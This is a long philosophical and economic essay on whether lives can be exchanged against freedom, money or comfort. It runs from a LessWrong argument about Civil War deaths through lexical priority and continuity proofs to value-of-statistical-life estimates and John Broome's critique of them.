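# Can human lives be traded against other goods in a moral calculation?

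## The objection and the words needed to state it

Governments, doctors, armies and private people sometimes have to choose between saving lives and securing something else, such as money, health or liberty. One way to choose is to calculate, by setting an exchange rate (the amount of one good that exactly makes up for losing a given amount of another) and comparing totals. Many people deny that such a rate exists for human lives, or think it wrong to use one. The doubt goes back to Aristotle, who thought some goods too different to measure in a single unit such as money, though he allowed that money might do for practical purposes, as the philosopher Ruth Chang recounts in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013).

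A small and bad-tempered example of the dispute took place in 2013 on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and decision-making. In a thread called *The best 15 words*, which had wandered a long way from its title, commenters were arguing about John Brown, the abolitionist who attacked the federal arsenal at Harpers Ferry in 1859 in the hope of starting a slave revolt. One of them called Brown extremely heroic, and added that if nobody could have avoided the American Civil War, it might as well have come sooner. Another answered with sarcasm. Slavery was so obviously evil that nobody needed a decision theory when they had their "trusty moral intuitions". But to be on the safe side, the commenter proposed to "shut up and multiply", a slogan on the site for trusting arithmetic over feeling. The war cost 750,000 lives and freed slightly fewer than 4 million people:

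750,000 ÷ 4,000,000 = 0.1875

A lifetime of slavery was therefore "evidently worth 18.75% of the death of a free person". The commenter found this absurdly high because, by the weights health economists give to illnesses, it implied that a slave suffers more than a patient with recurrent cancer and sepsis.

The replies disputed either the calculation's inputs or the moral drawn from it. One pointed out that abolition also spared later generations, then recalculated in years of life and found that the war passed the test. Another argued that the deaths were plainly justified. It said that one death for every two people freed would already be an "unbelievably lucky bargain", and that it was perverse even to hesitate at 18.75 deaths per 100 people freed.

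The economist Steven Landsburg had made the same calculation seriously three years earlier. In *Ten Score and One Year Ago* (2010), a post on the blog The Big Questions, Landsburg divided the number of people freed by the number of deaths and got over five people freed per death. This did not seem "an unreasonable ratio" to Landsburg, who granted that a reasonable person might disagree. One reader used the ratio to criticize Abraham Lincoln: "He traded the freedom of five people for the death of only one." Five and a third people freed per death is equivalent to 18.75% of a death per person freed. All these writers had the arithmetic right, but it did not reduce their disagreement.

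### The objection at full strength

Subtraction is sometimes clearly appropriate. In *Proportionality and Necessity*, the philosopher Thomas Hurka (2014) imagines a war to remove a dictator that will kill 10,000 civilians, where the dictator, left in power, would kill 100,000. Both figures count civilian deaths, so the war saves 90,000 lives on balance. The Civil War sum sets deaths against people released from slavery, and an objector can say that the sum is mistaken even if its numbers are right.

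The 18.75% is a ratio, about 19 deaths for every hundred people freed. We can't infer relative value from it alone, just as we can't infer from a car's average speed of 60 miles per hour that an hour is worth 60 miles. That inference needs a further premise, that a lifetime of slavery amounts to some fraction of a death. Given that premise, anyone who thinks the war was worth its dead, purely for the sake of the people it freed, must put the fraction at 18.75% or more.

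The objector denies that any number of years of slavery equals a death. A person who dies loses every remaining year and whatever those years would have held. A person in slavery is alive, but somebody else owns their labour, their body and their children. However many years of slavery are added together, they never become a death. The gains also went to different people from those who bore the losses. The dead soldier got nothing back when a stranger in Georgia went free. Chang reports that John Rawls thought the central mistake of theories that judge acts by their total results was to suppose that one person's benefit can compensate for another's hardship. If the objector is right, the division that produced 18.75% is meaningless, and the other commenters' attempts to correct it are a waste of effort.

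### Five claims under one name

Several different thoughts are packed into that objection. Somebody who protests that lives and freedom "can't be compared" may be making any of these claims:

- There is no common unit. ("Deaths and years of slavery are like litres and hours, and no scale has a place for both.")
- The options cannot be ranked. ("Fighting the war was not better than leaving slavery alone, nor worse, nor exactly as good.")
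- One good has absolute priority. ("No amount of freedom, for however many people, makes up for a single death.")
- A rate exists but nobody can know it. ("There is a true answer to how bad slavery is beside death, and no one will ever find it out.")
- Calculating is itself wrong. ("Whatever the answer may be, a decent person does not work out what the dead were worth.")

Goods are incommensurable when they have no common unit of measurement. Options are incomparable when neither is better and they are not equally good. Philosophers do not use these words consistently. Chang counts six senses of "incommensurable" in the literature on value and recommends keeping the word for goods that lack a common unit, while the legal philosopher Joseph Raz uses the two words interchangeably. Andersson and Hsieh, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, use "incommensurable"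 for options that are incomparable as defined here. A reader therefore has to check what a writer means by "incommensurable" in an argument about lives.

Absolute priority is also called lexical priority or trumping. In a weaker version, enough of one good outranks any amount of another. For example, someone might hold that losing forty years of life is worse than any amount of forced labour, but that losing one minute is not.

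Some of the five claims conflict. If no amount of freedom makes up for a death, then the war's outcome was the worse one however many people it freed. That is a ranking, so someone who believes in absolute priority cannot also say that the outcomes are unrankable. Someone who says that the rate is unknowable assumes that a rate exists, which requires the common unit that other objectors say is missing. Absolute priority does not require that the unit be missing. Andersson and Hsieh point out that one good could outrank any amount of another while the size of the gap remained exactly measurable. A person could also believe that calculating is wrong and still believe that the rate exists and that economists have found it.

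The conflict matters in practice because refusing a trade is ambiguous evidence. Some philosophers say that part of being a friend is regarding friendship and money as incomparable. Chang reports the reply that people who would never sell a friend would gladly give up money to have one, if friendship were for sale. This suggests they rank friendship far above money. If the two were incomparable, people should refuse to buy a friend as well as to sell one. Someone who refuses to put a price on a soldier's life may likewise be ranking the life very high or declining to rank it at all, and an observer can't tell which from the refusal alone.

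### Ranking without a unit

The most common slip in this subject is to move from "there is no unit" to "there is no ranking". Chang states outright that the first does not entail the second, and the history of the word bears this out. The Pythagoreans found that no ratio of whole numbers expresses the length of a square's diagonal in terms of its side. Side and diagonal were the original incommensurables. Yet anyone who looks at a square can see that the diagonal is longer. (Mathematicians have since put both lengths on the scale of real numbers, so the first famous case of a missing measure turned out not to be one.)

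People also ordinarily judge some harms to be worse than others without using numbers. In *What Rights May Be Defended by Means of War?*, Jeff McMahan separates aggressors who aim to kill, enslave or expel people from those who want only territory, resources or political control. He calls wars of the second kind "lesser aggression". He counts enslavement among the graver aims without assigning it a number, and most readers will accept that classification.

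An ordinal ranking gives only the order of the items, while a cardinal ranking also gives the size of the gaps between them. Temperature in Fahrenheit is cardinal in a limited way. The rise from 10 to 20 degrees is half the rise from 20 to 40, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the scale's zero is arbitrary. Length has a true zero, so a two-foot stick is twice as long as a one-foot stick. An exchange rate between slavery and death compares two losses, the drop from a free life to an enslaved one and the drop from a free life to death. Comparing the sizes of these losses requires a cardinal scale, but one like Fahrenheit is enough because the comparison doesn't need a true zero.

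Suppose everyone agrees that a free life is best, an enslaved life is worse, and early death is worst, though some people have thought slavery worse than death. If a free life scores 100 and death scores 0, an enslaved life could score 90. Slavery is then a tenth as bad as death, and freeing 4 million people makes up for 400,000 deaths, well short of the war's 750,000. If an enslaved life scores 10 instead, slavery is nine tenths as bad as death, and freeing the same people makes up for 3.6 million deaths. Both scores fit the agreed order, but the liberation outweighs the war's deaths only under the second.

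Someone without a cardinal scale can still judge the war. They can directly rank the history with the war and abolition against the history with neither. They may also have a rough scale. In Chang's account, Derek Parfit suggested that precision comes in degrees, so that a critic can compare two poets more exactly than they can compare a poet with a historian. A person who could say only that a lifetime of slavery is between a third and nine tenths as bad as death would have no exact rate, but that entire range is above 18.75%.

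Any ranking is also a ranking in some respect. The war was worse than no war in terms of deaths in battle, but better in terms of the number of people in bondage. The dispute is over which was better all things considered. Chang distinguishes this kind of difficulty from nonsense, such as asking whether the number four is tastier than a dream, when tastiness applies to neither. Death and enslavement are both terrible for the people who undergo them, so "which is worse for someone?" is at least a question of the right form. An objector who calls the division meaningless needs a better reason than that the two harms differ.

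### Better outcomes and permitted acts

A doctor in an emergency room could save lives for 20 hours a day but works 16, and spends some of the remaining time on good meals. Chang uses this case to argue against the idea that human life outranks the pleasure of eating in every choice, since the doctor does not seem to have misjudged anything. A defender of absolute priority could reply that perhaps the outcome with the extra patients alive is better and the doctor is still allowed to go to dinner.

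The answer depends on distinguishing which outcome is better from what a person may do. Just war theory sets conditions a war must meet to be morally justified. The war needs a just cause, and its destruction must not be out of proportion to the relevant good it does. Hurka notes in *Proportionality in the Morality of War* that a war with the best overall effects can still be wrong if it lacks a just cause. He also holds that some benefits do not count in a war's favour. If fighting would lift the world out of a recession, as the Second World War ended the depression of the 1930s, people would be better off, but this could not help to justify the killing. Conversely, the Gulf War of 1991 did not become disproportionate merely because the money it cost would have done more good as development aid in Africa.

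The same distinction came up in comments on LessWrong. One commenter described two people about to shoot someone tied to a tree, and asked the writer who gave the 18.75% figure whether a bystander may shoot both to save the one. Many people would say yes, even though the outcome is worse by number of deaths, two instead of one.

Absolute priority can therefore mean either that a death is a worse outcome than any amount of slavery, or that nobody may kill an innocent person, whatever the gain. These two versions are easy to confuse. Someone who holds the second, a rule about acts, can concede that the war left the world better off, even by a wide margin, and still condemn those who chose it. Chang adds that moderate versions of such rules give way when the stakes are high enough, for instance to prevent a nuclear holocaust. Anyone who accepts a moderate version has to say how high the stakes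 must be, which again requires some comparison of amounts.

### Moral intuitions on both sides

A moral intuition is a judgment that something is right, wrong, better or worse that seems true to a person without their having worked it out from other beliefs. For example, nearly everyone has the intuition that it is wrong to torture a child for fun. An intuition can be mistaken, and a person can give one up after reflection. It also doesn't have to be a gut reaction, since some intuitions are about quite abstract principles.

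Counting relies on moral intuitions too, although the sarcasm about "trusty moral intuitions" suggests a contest between people who feel and people who count. The arithmetic doesn't show that 18.75% is too high. The commenter judged it too high by picturing a very sick patient and finding it incredible that slavery could be worse. The reply that it was perverse to hesitate came from picturing slavery and finding the opposite. (The commenter later said they didn't believe in adding up welfare and only disliked hypocrisy.) The multiplication also relies on an intuition, that freeing two people does twice as much good as freeing one. The objector has no proof that years of slavery never add up to a death, but it seems evident to them and they reason from there.

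Philosophers who write about war mostly argue in the same way and admit it. Hurka observes that intuitions about individual self-defence are often clearer than intuitions about war, so he argues from self-defence to war, while warning that the two may differ and that the method cannot be decisive. The method works best where people share the intuition they start from. Here many people are drawn to two conflicting intuitions. One is that each further person freed adds as much good as the last, so freeing enough people must outweigh any fixed number of deaths. The other is that no amount of slavery is as bad as a death.

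## What must be true for an exchange rate to exist

Those two intuitions rank the same options differently. We can write each option as a pair of numbers, lives saved and years of slavery ended, so that (100, 3,000) stands for a policy that saves 100 people and ends 3,000 years of slavery. Someone who thinks that enough freedom outweighs a death will sometimes choose the option that saves fewer lives. Someone who gives life lexical priority will always choose the option that saves more lives and will compare the years only to break a tie, just as words in a dictionary are ordered by their second letter only when their first letters match. A lexical ranking has no exchange rate, and economists have known since the 1950s which conditions a ranking must meet to have one.

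### Completeness and transitivity

*Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) describes a person's preferences as answers to a questionnaire. For every two options, x and y, the questionnaire offers three boxes: I prefer x, I prefer y, or I find them equally desirable. It has no box for "I can't compare them". Completeness means that the person ticks a box for every pair. Transitivity means that a person who ranks x no lower than y, and y no lower than z, also ranks x no lower than z. A ranking can have either property without the other. A mother who ranks one holiday above another only when all her children do has transitive but incomplete preferences, because she has no ranking when her children disagree. Someone who judges by three criteria and follows the majority can answer every question and still prefer a to b, b to c and c to a.

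People's stated preferences are often intransitive. Osborne and Rubinstein ran an online questionnaire with 36 comparisons among nine holiday packages, and only 15% of about 1,300 respondents gave fully transitive answers. A quarter gave intransitive answers about three weekends in Paris, two of which were the same package with its features listed in a different order. People who learn of such a mistake tend to be embarrassed and change their answers, so transitivity is still a reasonable standard for a considered ranking. Completeness is more controversial where lives and freedom are concerned, and the main argument against it relies on small improvements to one of the options.

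If the options can be put in a list, these two conditions are enough to give every option a number, with higher numbers for better options. Lexical priority can have numbers too. Counting in whole lives and whole years, score each option as

lives + years ÷ (years + 1)

The fraction never reaches 1, so ending any number of years of slavery can't make up for a life. Saving ten people and freeing nobody scores 10, while saving nine people and ending a million years of slavery scores 9.999999. Every option has a score, but there is no exchange rate, because a rate requires different options that are equally good, and here no two different options have the same score.

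### Continuity and indifference curves

Continuity supplies the missing ties. It requires that no good be so important that a lesser good cannot outweigh a small enough chance of losing it. Economists also use a version about amounts rather than chances: if x is better than y, then anything close enough to x is better than anything close enough to y. This version needs amounts that vary smoothly. Osborne and Rubinstein concede that it makes little sense to talk of π tables, and treat smooth amounts as a convenience. A fraction of a life could stand for part of a lifespan.

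Giving lives lexical priority violates the condition. It ranks saving ten lives and ending 1,000 years of slavery above saving ten lives alone, but the ranking reverses if the first option saves even slightly less than ten lives.

Now suppose that (9, 5,000) is better than (10, 0), which is better than (9, 0). As the years rise from 0 to 5,000, the nine-life option goes from worse than (10, 0) to better. Osborne and Rubinstein point out that if the preference is continuous, the two options must be equally good at some point in between. If that point is 100 years, then 100 years of slavery ended exactly make up for the tenth life.

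All the options that are exactly as good as (10, 0) form an indifference curve. With lives on the horizontal axis and years on the vertical, it slopes downward, since fewer lives must come with more years. Its steepness at any point is the exchange rate there. A value function V gives each curve a number, higher for better curves. Dean, in *Utility Maximization 2*, a set of lecture notes, proves that a complete, transitive and continuous ranking always has one. The proof first numbers the options whose amounts are fractions, which can be listed, and then gives each remaining option a number based on those it beats. Where V is smooth,

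exchange rate = (value of a little more life saved) ÷ (value of a little more slavery ended)

with both values taken per unit, or in calculus notation (∂V/∂L) ÷ (∂V/∂Y), where L is lives and Y is years.

V's scores matter only for the order they give the options. Tripling every score and subtracting seven changes neither that order nor the exchange rate. So a person can have an exchange rate without judging how much worse one thing is than another. Ranking a free life above an enslaved one, and an enslaved one above death, gave no rate because it ranked only three items. A ranking of every combination of amounts does give one.

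### A rate that changes with the amounts

An exchange rate can exist without being fixed. Suppose that V is lives multiplied by years. This formula is easy to compute, but nobody should believe it, because it makes freeing a million people worthless unless somebody's life is also saved. Under this formula, every option in the table has a value of 10,000, so all are equally good.

| Lives saved | Years of slavery ended | Extra years needed for the last life given up |
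|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | |
| 9 | 1,111 | 111 |
| 8 | 1,250 | 139 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 333 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 1,667 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 5,000 |

The number of years of freedom exchanged for one life rises from 111 to 5,000 as fewer lives are left to give up. A person with these preferences trades lives against freedom at every point on the curve, but would be right to deny that a life is worth any particular number of years.

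Continuity rules out strict lexical priority, but a changing exchange rate can still allow a weaker form. If both amounts in the formula lives + years ÷ (years + 1) vary smoothly, the ranking becomes continuous. Years of slavery then make up for small enough fractions of a life, but no number of years makes up for a whole life.

Martin Smith notes in *How to Model Lexical Priority* that any formula like this has a serious drawback. It gives almost no weight to the millionth person's suffering, merely because others are suffering too. The last person freed from suffering gains as much as the first, whereas a consumer with ten sacks of potatoes may reasonably care less about an eleventh.

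A constant rate requires two more things. One is additive separability, which means that the ranking's value function adds a score for lives to a separate score for years. Left and right shoes fail this test, because an extra left shoe is worth nothing without a right one. *On Conditional Chisini Means and Risk Measures* (2022) restates in its appendix the economist Gérard Debreu's theorem about when such sums exist. The ranking must be complete, transitive and continuous, more than two of the goods must matter, and any good on which two options agree must make no difference to their order. The sum is then unique except for its scale and starting point. If there are only two goods, such as lives and years, a further condition is needed.

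The other requirement is linearity: each additional unit must add as much as the one before. Additive separability alone does not secure this. The multiplication formula is additive in disguise, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and its rate still varied from 111 to 5,000. With linearity as well, the value function is

V = aL + bY

and a life is worth a ÷ b years everywhere. The indifference curves are parallel straight lines. The LessWrong commenter and Landsburg both assumed linearity when they read their ratios as the price of a death.

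### Debreu's proof about lexical priority

Debreu also proved, in a 1954 footnote, that no ordinary value function can represent a lexical ranking when amounts vary smoothly. Osborne and Rubinstein give the full proof.

Suppose there were such a function, u. For any amount of lives x, the option (x, 1) is better than (x, 0), so u(x, 1) is larger than u(x, 0), which leaves a gap between the two numbers. No two amounts of lives have overlapping gaps, because if a is larger than b, however slightly, then (a, 0) is better than (b, 1), so a's whole gap lies above b's. A fraction, meaning a ratio of whole numbers, lies between any two different numbers, so we can choose one from inside each gap. Each amount of lives then has a fraction that it shares with no other amount. But Georg Cantor showed that this is impossible, because fractions can be put in a list, first, second, third and so on, while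 the amounts of lives, like the points on a line, are too numerous for any list. So u does not exist.

Debreu's proof depends on amounts that vary continuously. When lives and years are counted in whole numbers, a scoring formula can represent lexical priority. The proof also doesn't show that lexical priority is confused, since the ranking is complete and transitive. An objector who puts life first can accept the proof and conclude that a single numerical scale was the wrong tool.

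### Tiny risks of death

When outcomes are certain, lexical priority for lives can be impossible to tell apart from a very high exchange rate. Suppose at most 200 million years of slavery are at stake. A rate of 201 million years per life then ranks options with whole numbers of deaths exactly as lexical priority does, because there is never enough slavery to outweigh one death. The two views differ when an option carries only a chance of a death. At that rate, a one-in-a-billion chance of a death is equivalent to about 0.2 years of slavery, so ending a single year of slavery justifies the risk, whereas under lexical priority it never does.

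The modern theory of choice under risk, founded by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, includes a continuity axiom. According to the axiom, if outcome A is better than B and B is better than C, there is some probability p, strictly between 0 and 1, at which getting B for certain is as good as a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. If A is an evening without a headache, B an evening with one, and C death, the axiom implies that a small enough chance of death is worth taking to be rid of the headache.

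Critics of lexical priority say that nearly everyone already accepts small risks of death for the sake of lesser goods. People drive to the pharmacy for painkillers, although they know that somebody may die on the road. If life had lexical priority over comfort, even the smallest chance of death would oblige them to stay at home. And if relieving a headache can justify a small risk of death, preventing years of slavery surely can too.

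Smith explains why calling death infinitely bad doesn't help defenders of lexical priority. A doctor who must choose between a drug with a 20% chance of killing the patient and one with a 1% chance should obviously choose the safer drug, but any fraction of an infinite loss is infinite, so the two come out equally bad. Another reply is to score each outcome with two numbers, deaths first and headaches second. This correctly favors the safer drug, but it still forbids the drive, because any chance of death outweighs any number of headaches.

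A defender can then add a threshold below which a risk counts as zero. With the threshold at one in five million, a drive that carries a one-in-ten-million risk becomes permissible, and an innocent death still outranks any number of headaches. On this account, people who drive to the pharmacy are ignoring the risk, and their behaviour doesn't show that they have weighed it against anything. The trouble is that ignored risks add up. Smith imagines a pile of ten million pills, one of them poisoned and the rest painkillers. Handing a friend one pill falls under the threshold. Hand the whole pile to ten million people, one pill each, and somebody will certainly die. (Smith keeps a threshold but bases it on how abnormal an outcome would be, instead of how improbable.)

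Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, in *Value and Unacceptable Risk* (2005), proved that it is hard to accept small risks of small losses, such as a dented car, while rejecting any risk of death for a trivial gain. Suppose that a person ranks options transitively, treats equally good outcomes as interchangeable within a gamble, and accepts that a chance of a small gain makes up for a risk of a small loss. Then a chance of a small gain must also make up for some risk of a huge loss. Roughly, one can replace the small loss in the first gamble with an equally good gamble whose worst outcome is slightly worse, and repeat this until the worst outcome is death. Stefánsson, in *Continuity and catastrophic risk* (2021), reached a similar conclusion from transitivity and a weak principle about trade-offs.

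Arrhenius and Rabinowicz draw only cautious conclusions from this. Someone who always refuses to take a microscopic risk to gain a dollar will forgo many dollars over time to avoid a total risk that may still be very small. One can reply that a single refusal may be reasonable even if a general policy of refusing is not. This reply helps a private person more than a government, which mostly decides by policy.

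### From one's own risk to other people's lives

A person who drives to buy painkillers for herself both takes the risk and gets the benefit, so her choice shows at most that she doesn't give her own life lexical priority over her own comfort. In the Civil War, the people who died and the people who were freed were mostly different. In Smith's version of the drive, the painkillers are for a friend and the person killed would be an innocent stranger. Most people would still make the trip, which partly answers the objection that the driver risks only her own life for her own benefit. But each stranger's risk is tiny, and strangers also benefit from living where people may drive, whereas a conscript sent into battle runs a large risk, mainly for the benefit of others.

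McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, state premises that would close the distance. Imagine a society of 1,000 people in which five are enslaved. A war would free all five and kill one other person. Under these premises, the war is better for society exactly when one person, thinking only of her own welfare, would rather face a 1 in 1,000 chance of being killed than a 5 in 1,000 chance of being enslaved. The argument has three steps:

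1. It makes no difference who in particular is killed or enslaved, so an even lottery over the whole population is as good as a fixed list of victims. (Two-Stage Anonymity.)
2. Only each person's own chances matter, so that lottery is as good as one with the same odds in which everybody shares a single fate. (Anteriority.)
3. When everybody shares a single fate, society's ranking is the same as the individual's. (Reduction to Prospects.)

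The first step is the controversial one. A commenter on a summary of *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* observed that this step makes flipping a coin between two people no better than simply picking one. Anyone who thinks drawing lots for a deadly duty is fairer than choosing the victim will reject the step, and without it we can't draw conclusions about the war from how people treat their own risks. Some people also reject the second step because it ignores whether people suffer together or some suffer while others prosper. Even if we accept all three steps, they establish only which outcome is better, and a rule against killing innocent people could still forbid the war.

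The everyday-risk argument is therefore strong against the claim that no chance of death is worth taking for a lesser good, but much weaker against the objection to making one person die for another's benefit.

### Calculation without continuity or completeness

Moral calculation is still possible without continuity or completeness. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that many people regard as the best formal argument for adding up welfare. He assumed that each person's ranking of risky options is complete, continuous and satisfies independence, which means that mixing two options with the same chance of a third does not change their order. He assumed the same of society's ranking, and that it matches its members' rankings whenever they all agree. It follows that society ranks options by a weighted sum of individual welfare.

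*Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2019) keeps independence and the link between society and its members, but drops continuity and completeness. It adds a requirement to deal with gaps in the rankings. Roughly, if two options are equally good for everyone else and one person's ranking leaves them incomparable, society's ranking does too. Society's ranking still comes from summing individual welfare, but each person's welfare may now be a table of numbers. The rows stand for different acceptable ways of weighing goods, and one option is better than another only if it is better in every row. The columns stand for levels of priority, and a later column matters only when the earlier ones tie.

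In their example, a person finds fame and love roughly comparable and money infinitely less important than either, so money matters to her only as a tiebreaker. She can't rank one unit of fame against one unit of love, but she prefers two units of either to one of the other.

The same method works for lives and slavery. Suppose that reasonable weights run from 20 to 60 years of slavery per life, and that one policy saves 100 lives while a rival saves nobody but ends some years of slavery. The 100 lives are then worth between 2,000 and 6,000 years. If the rival ends 1,000 years, saving the lives is better at every reasonable weight, and if it ends 8,000, the rival is. If it ends 4,000, the better policy depends on the weight, so the calculation doesn't rank them. McCarthy and colleagues show that restoring completeness reduces the table to a single row, and that restoring continuity reduces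 it, apart from a technicality, to a single column, so that with both conditions welfare is one number again.

A table with several rows is more useful in practice than one with a second column. Several rows leave a band of undecided cases, with clear answers on either side. If lives were in the first column and freedom in the second, freedom would affect a decision only when the policies had exactly the same expected number of deaths, which almost never happens with large policies.

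## Rates taken from the risks people accept for money

A drive to the pharmacy exchanges a small risk of death for relief from a headache, but we can't put a number on that trade. Trades between risk and money are easier to measure, such as when a builder takes a more dangerous job for higher pay or a parent pays extra for a car with better brakes. Economists use these trades to calculate the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the amount people pay for a small cut in the risk of death divided by the size of that cut. Governments use the VSL to decide how much a crash barrier or a clean-air rule is worth.

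### The price of a small risk

Suppose that a town of 10,000 people can buy a safety measure that cuts each resident's risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, and that each resident would pay up to $1,000 for it. On average the measure prevents one death, and the residents together would pay

10,000 × $1,000 = $10 million

So the VSL in this town is $10 million. Dividing one resident's $1,000 by the 1/10,000 change in risk gives the same figure. No resident has offered to pay $10 million, and most could not. The death is called "statistical" because nobody knows which resident would have died.

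A VSL is an exchange rate in the sense of the last section. Draw a person's indifference curves with money on one axis and the chance of survival on the other, and the VSL is their steepness at the point where the person now stands. Feldman (1997), in *Probabilistic Value of Life vs. Deterministic Value of Time*, derives a formula for it, using "utility" for how good an outcome is from the person's own point of view:

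VSL = (utility if alive − utility if dead) ÷ (utility of one more dollar)

A person's value of a statistical life (VSL) can be high because they have a lot to lose by dying, or only because they have so much money that another dollar matters little to them. Two people with the same amount to lose by dying can therefore have very different VSLs if one is much richer.

Economists had put money values on lives long before they used this method. In 1683 Sir William Petty valued each head of the population at £80, and adults at twice that, as Linnerooth (1982) recounts in *Murdering Statistical Lives*. A later method, still usual in courtrooms, was to add up what the dead person would have earned, which gives a pensioner's life almost no value. A third was to look at what governments had already spent. Conversable Economist's *The Origins of the Value of a Statistical Life Concept* (2014) describes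 how an analyst named Carlson examined a US Air Force ejection system that would cost $80 million to design and would save one to three lives a year. Carlson calculated that the Air Force was valuing a pilot's life at $1.17 million to $9 million, or more. According to Linnerooth, Carlson also found that $1,099 could prevent a death on the highway. Moving money from ejection seats to roads would therefore have saved many more people.

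The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the term "value of a statistical life" in a 1968 essay, *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*. He saw no reason why a man's future earnings should match what he would pay to reduce his own chance of dying. He also set aside the death of a named individual, which involves guilt, awe and religion, unlike an ordinary purchase. Small changes in everyone's risk of death are more like ordinary purchases, since people already buy and sell them. Banzhaf (2014), in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life*, says that Schelling hoped to avoid the "moral thicket" of valuing life by focusing on these small risks, but that doing so only added to the moral difficulties.

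### Wages, surveys and speed limits

Most American estimates come from wages. If two jobs are alike except that each year one kills one more worker in every 10,000 and pays $1,000 more, workers who take the riskier job accept $10 million per expected extra death. Real jobs differ in other ways too, so researchers collect wages and death rates for many occupations and use statistics to remove the effects of education, experience, region and other factors.

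Factors that researchers can't observe distort these estimates. Dangerous jobs are often dirty and exhausting too, and part of the extra pay may be for that. Workers may not know the risks. People who mind danger least are the most likely to take dangerous work, so their pay understates what other people would demand. Feldman complains that estimates vary wildly and that some results are absurd, such as the finding that union members value their lives far more than other workers do (a more likely explanation is that unions bargain well). Feldman also points out that some people pay to take risks. Mountaineers have paid guides $60,000 to climb Everest, at a risk of death that Feldman put at about 20%, which implies a value of a statistical life of minus $300,000.

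Surveys avoid some of these problems by asking people directly what they would pay. *Michael Jones-Lee and the value of statistical life, health and safety* (Loomes and Sugden 2022) describes how Jones-Lee did much to establish such surveys in Britain. But people have no feel for tiny probabilities. Someone might offer $100 to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000 and only $120 to remove one ten times larger. The first answer implies a VSL of $10 million and the second $1.2 million.

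The British researchers tried to get round this by a chain of easier questions. A respondent says what she would pay for a quick cure of a minor injury, then what risk of a worse injury would be as bad as the minor one, then what risk of death would be as bad as the worse injury. If the answers are £1,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 20, a death comes out at

£1,000 × 100 × 20 = £2 million

Errors at the two links multiply, so someone who gives half the right probability at both quadruples the result. Thomas and Waddington (2019) reject the surveys behind the British figure and think the surveyors' defences of them have been refuted.

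In *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life* (2004), Orley Ashenfelter and Michael Greenstone used a change in the law instead. In 1987 the federal government let states raise the limit on rural interstate highways from 55 to 65 miles per hour. Only some did, and urban interstates kept the old limit, so roads with the higher limit could be compared with roads without it. The higher limit raised speeds by about 2.5 miles per hour and death rates by about 35%. In the 21 states with full data that adopted it, drivers saved about 125,000 hours for each extra death. At the average hourly wage, that time was worth $1.54 million in 1997 dollars.

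The figure of $1.54 million is an upper limit on the VSL. If the adopting states had valued a life at more than that, the saved time would not have been worth the deaths. This inference assumes that legislators knew roughly what would happen and did what drivers in their states wanted. The limit also falls by half if people value an hour in the car at half their wage instead of their full wage. The sampling error alone was around a third of the estimate.

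The US Department of Transportation's 2025 guidance for grant applicants values a prevented death at $13.2 million in 2023 dollars, more than four times the speed-limit figure after inflation. The Environmental Protection Agency's long-standing value is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, although in January 2026 the agency stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone. Britain's Department for Transport uses a little over £2 million. Much of the gap between the American and British figures probably comes from method, since the American figures are based mainly on wages and the British one on surveys. Americans are also richer than Britons, but not by nearly enough to explain the gap.

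In *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, Hubbell and Krupnick (2026) argue that this uncertainty is acceptable in policy work. They cite a 2025 review by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, which compared 277 studies from 49 countries, and note that agencies already test how their conclusions change with different values. This is a fair defence when a rule passes at both $3 million and $13 million, but when a rule passes only at the higher figure, the choice of method determines whether it passes.

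### Broome's argument about the person who dies

The philosopher and economist John Broome thinks the method is wrong in principle, in which case better data would not help. *Trying to Value a Life* (Broome 1978) starts from a standard justification for adding up costs and benefits in money. It defines the cost of a harm as the sum that would fully compensate the person harmed, and the value of a benefit as what the person who gains would pay for it. If a project's benefits add up to more than its costs, the gainers could compensate the losers and still have something left, leaving nobody worse off.

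Now suppose that the project will kill somebody at once, and that he can't leave money to anyone. No finite sum compensates him, because he can't use money once he is dead. His death then has an infinite cost, and any project that kills even one person and saves nobody fails the test. That can't be right either, since such a project might spare millions of people great suffering.

The economist E. J. Mishan had proposed a way out. Public projects seldom kill people whom anyone can name in advance. They raise many people's risks slightly, and people will accept a modest payment for a slightly higher risk. The analyst adds up those payments and counts the total as the cost. Broome replies with five cases:

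- Nobody knows today who will die, but everybody will know tomorrow. The project passes today and would fail tomorrow by an infinite margin.
- A computer has put the victims' names in a sealed box. The project passes as long as nobody opens it.
- The government knows the names and keeps them from the victims, who therefore settle for very little.
- One project will kill a known person and another will kill a thousand unknown people. Mishan's method prefers the second.
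- People may ignore a risk of 1 in 10 million and ask nothing for it. A country of 50 million could then kill five people at random and record no cost.

In each case the price is low only because the victims don't know they will die. A person who accepts $1,000 for a 1 in 10,000 risk, and then dies of it, accepted only because she didn't know it would kill her. Broome says the government has better information than these prices provide, so it can't use the usual defence of rough estimates, that nothing better is available. It doesn't know who will die, but it knows that somebody will, and that no payment would be enough for that person. The justification for the project was that nobody would end up worse off, but the person who dies is plainly worse off.

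Broome does not conclude that life is infinitely valuable. The compensation test can show that a project is good, if everyone comes out ahead, but failing the test doesn't show that a project is bad. If compensation were paid in roses, no number of them would make up for any serious loss, so a great many worthwhile projects would seem to have infinite costs, only because roses are a poor measure of loss. Money can measure larger losses than roses can, but Broome writes that it is "not long enough to encompass life and death".

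### Replies to Broome

Buchanan and Faith (1979), in *Trying again to value a life*, defended the ordinary method by appeal to consent. In a passage that Usher (1985) quotes in *The Value of Life for Decision Making in the Public Sector*, they say that the only test of whether one project is better for everyone than another is whether everyone affected agrees to it. If all the residents accept the risk along with the payment, the project passes. Usher agrees with them and thinks Broome is wrong.

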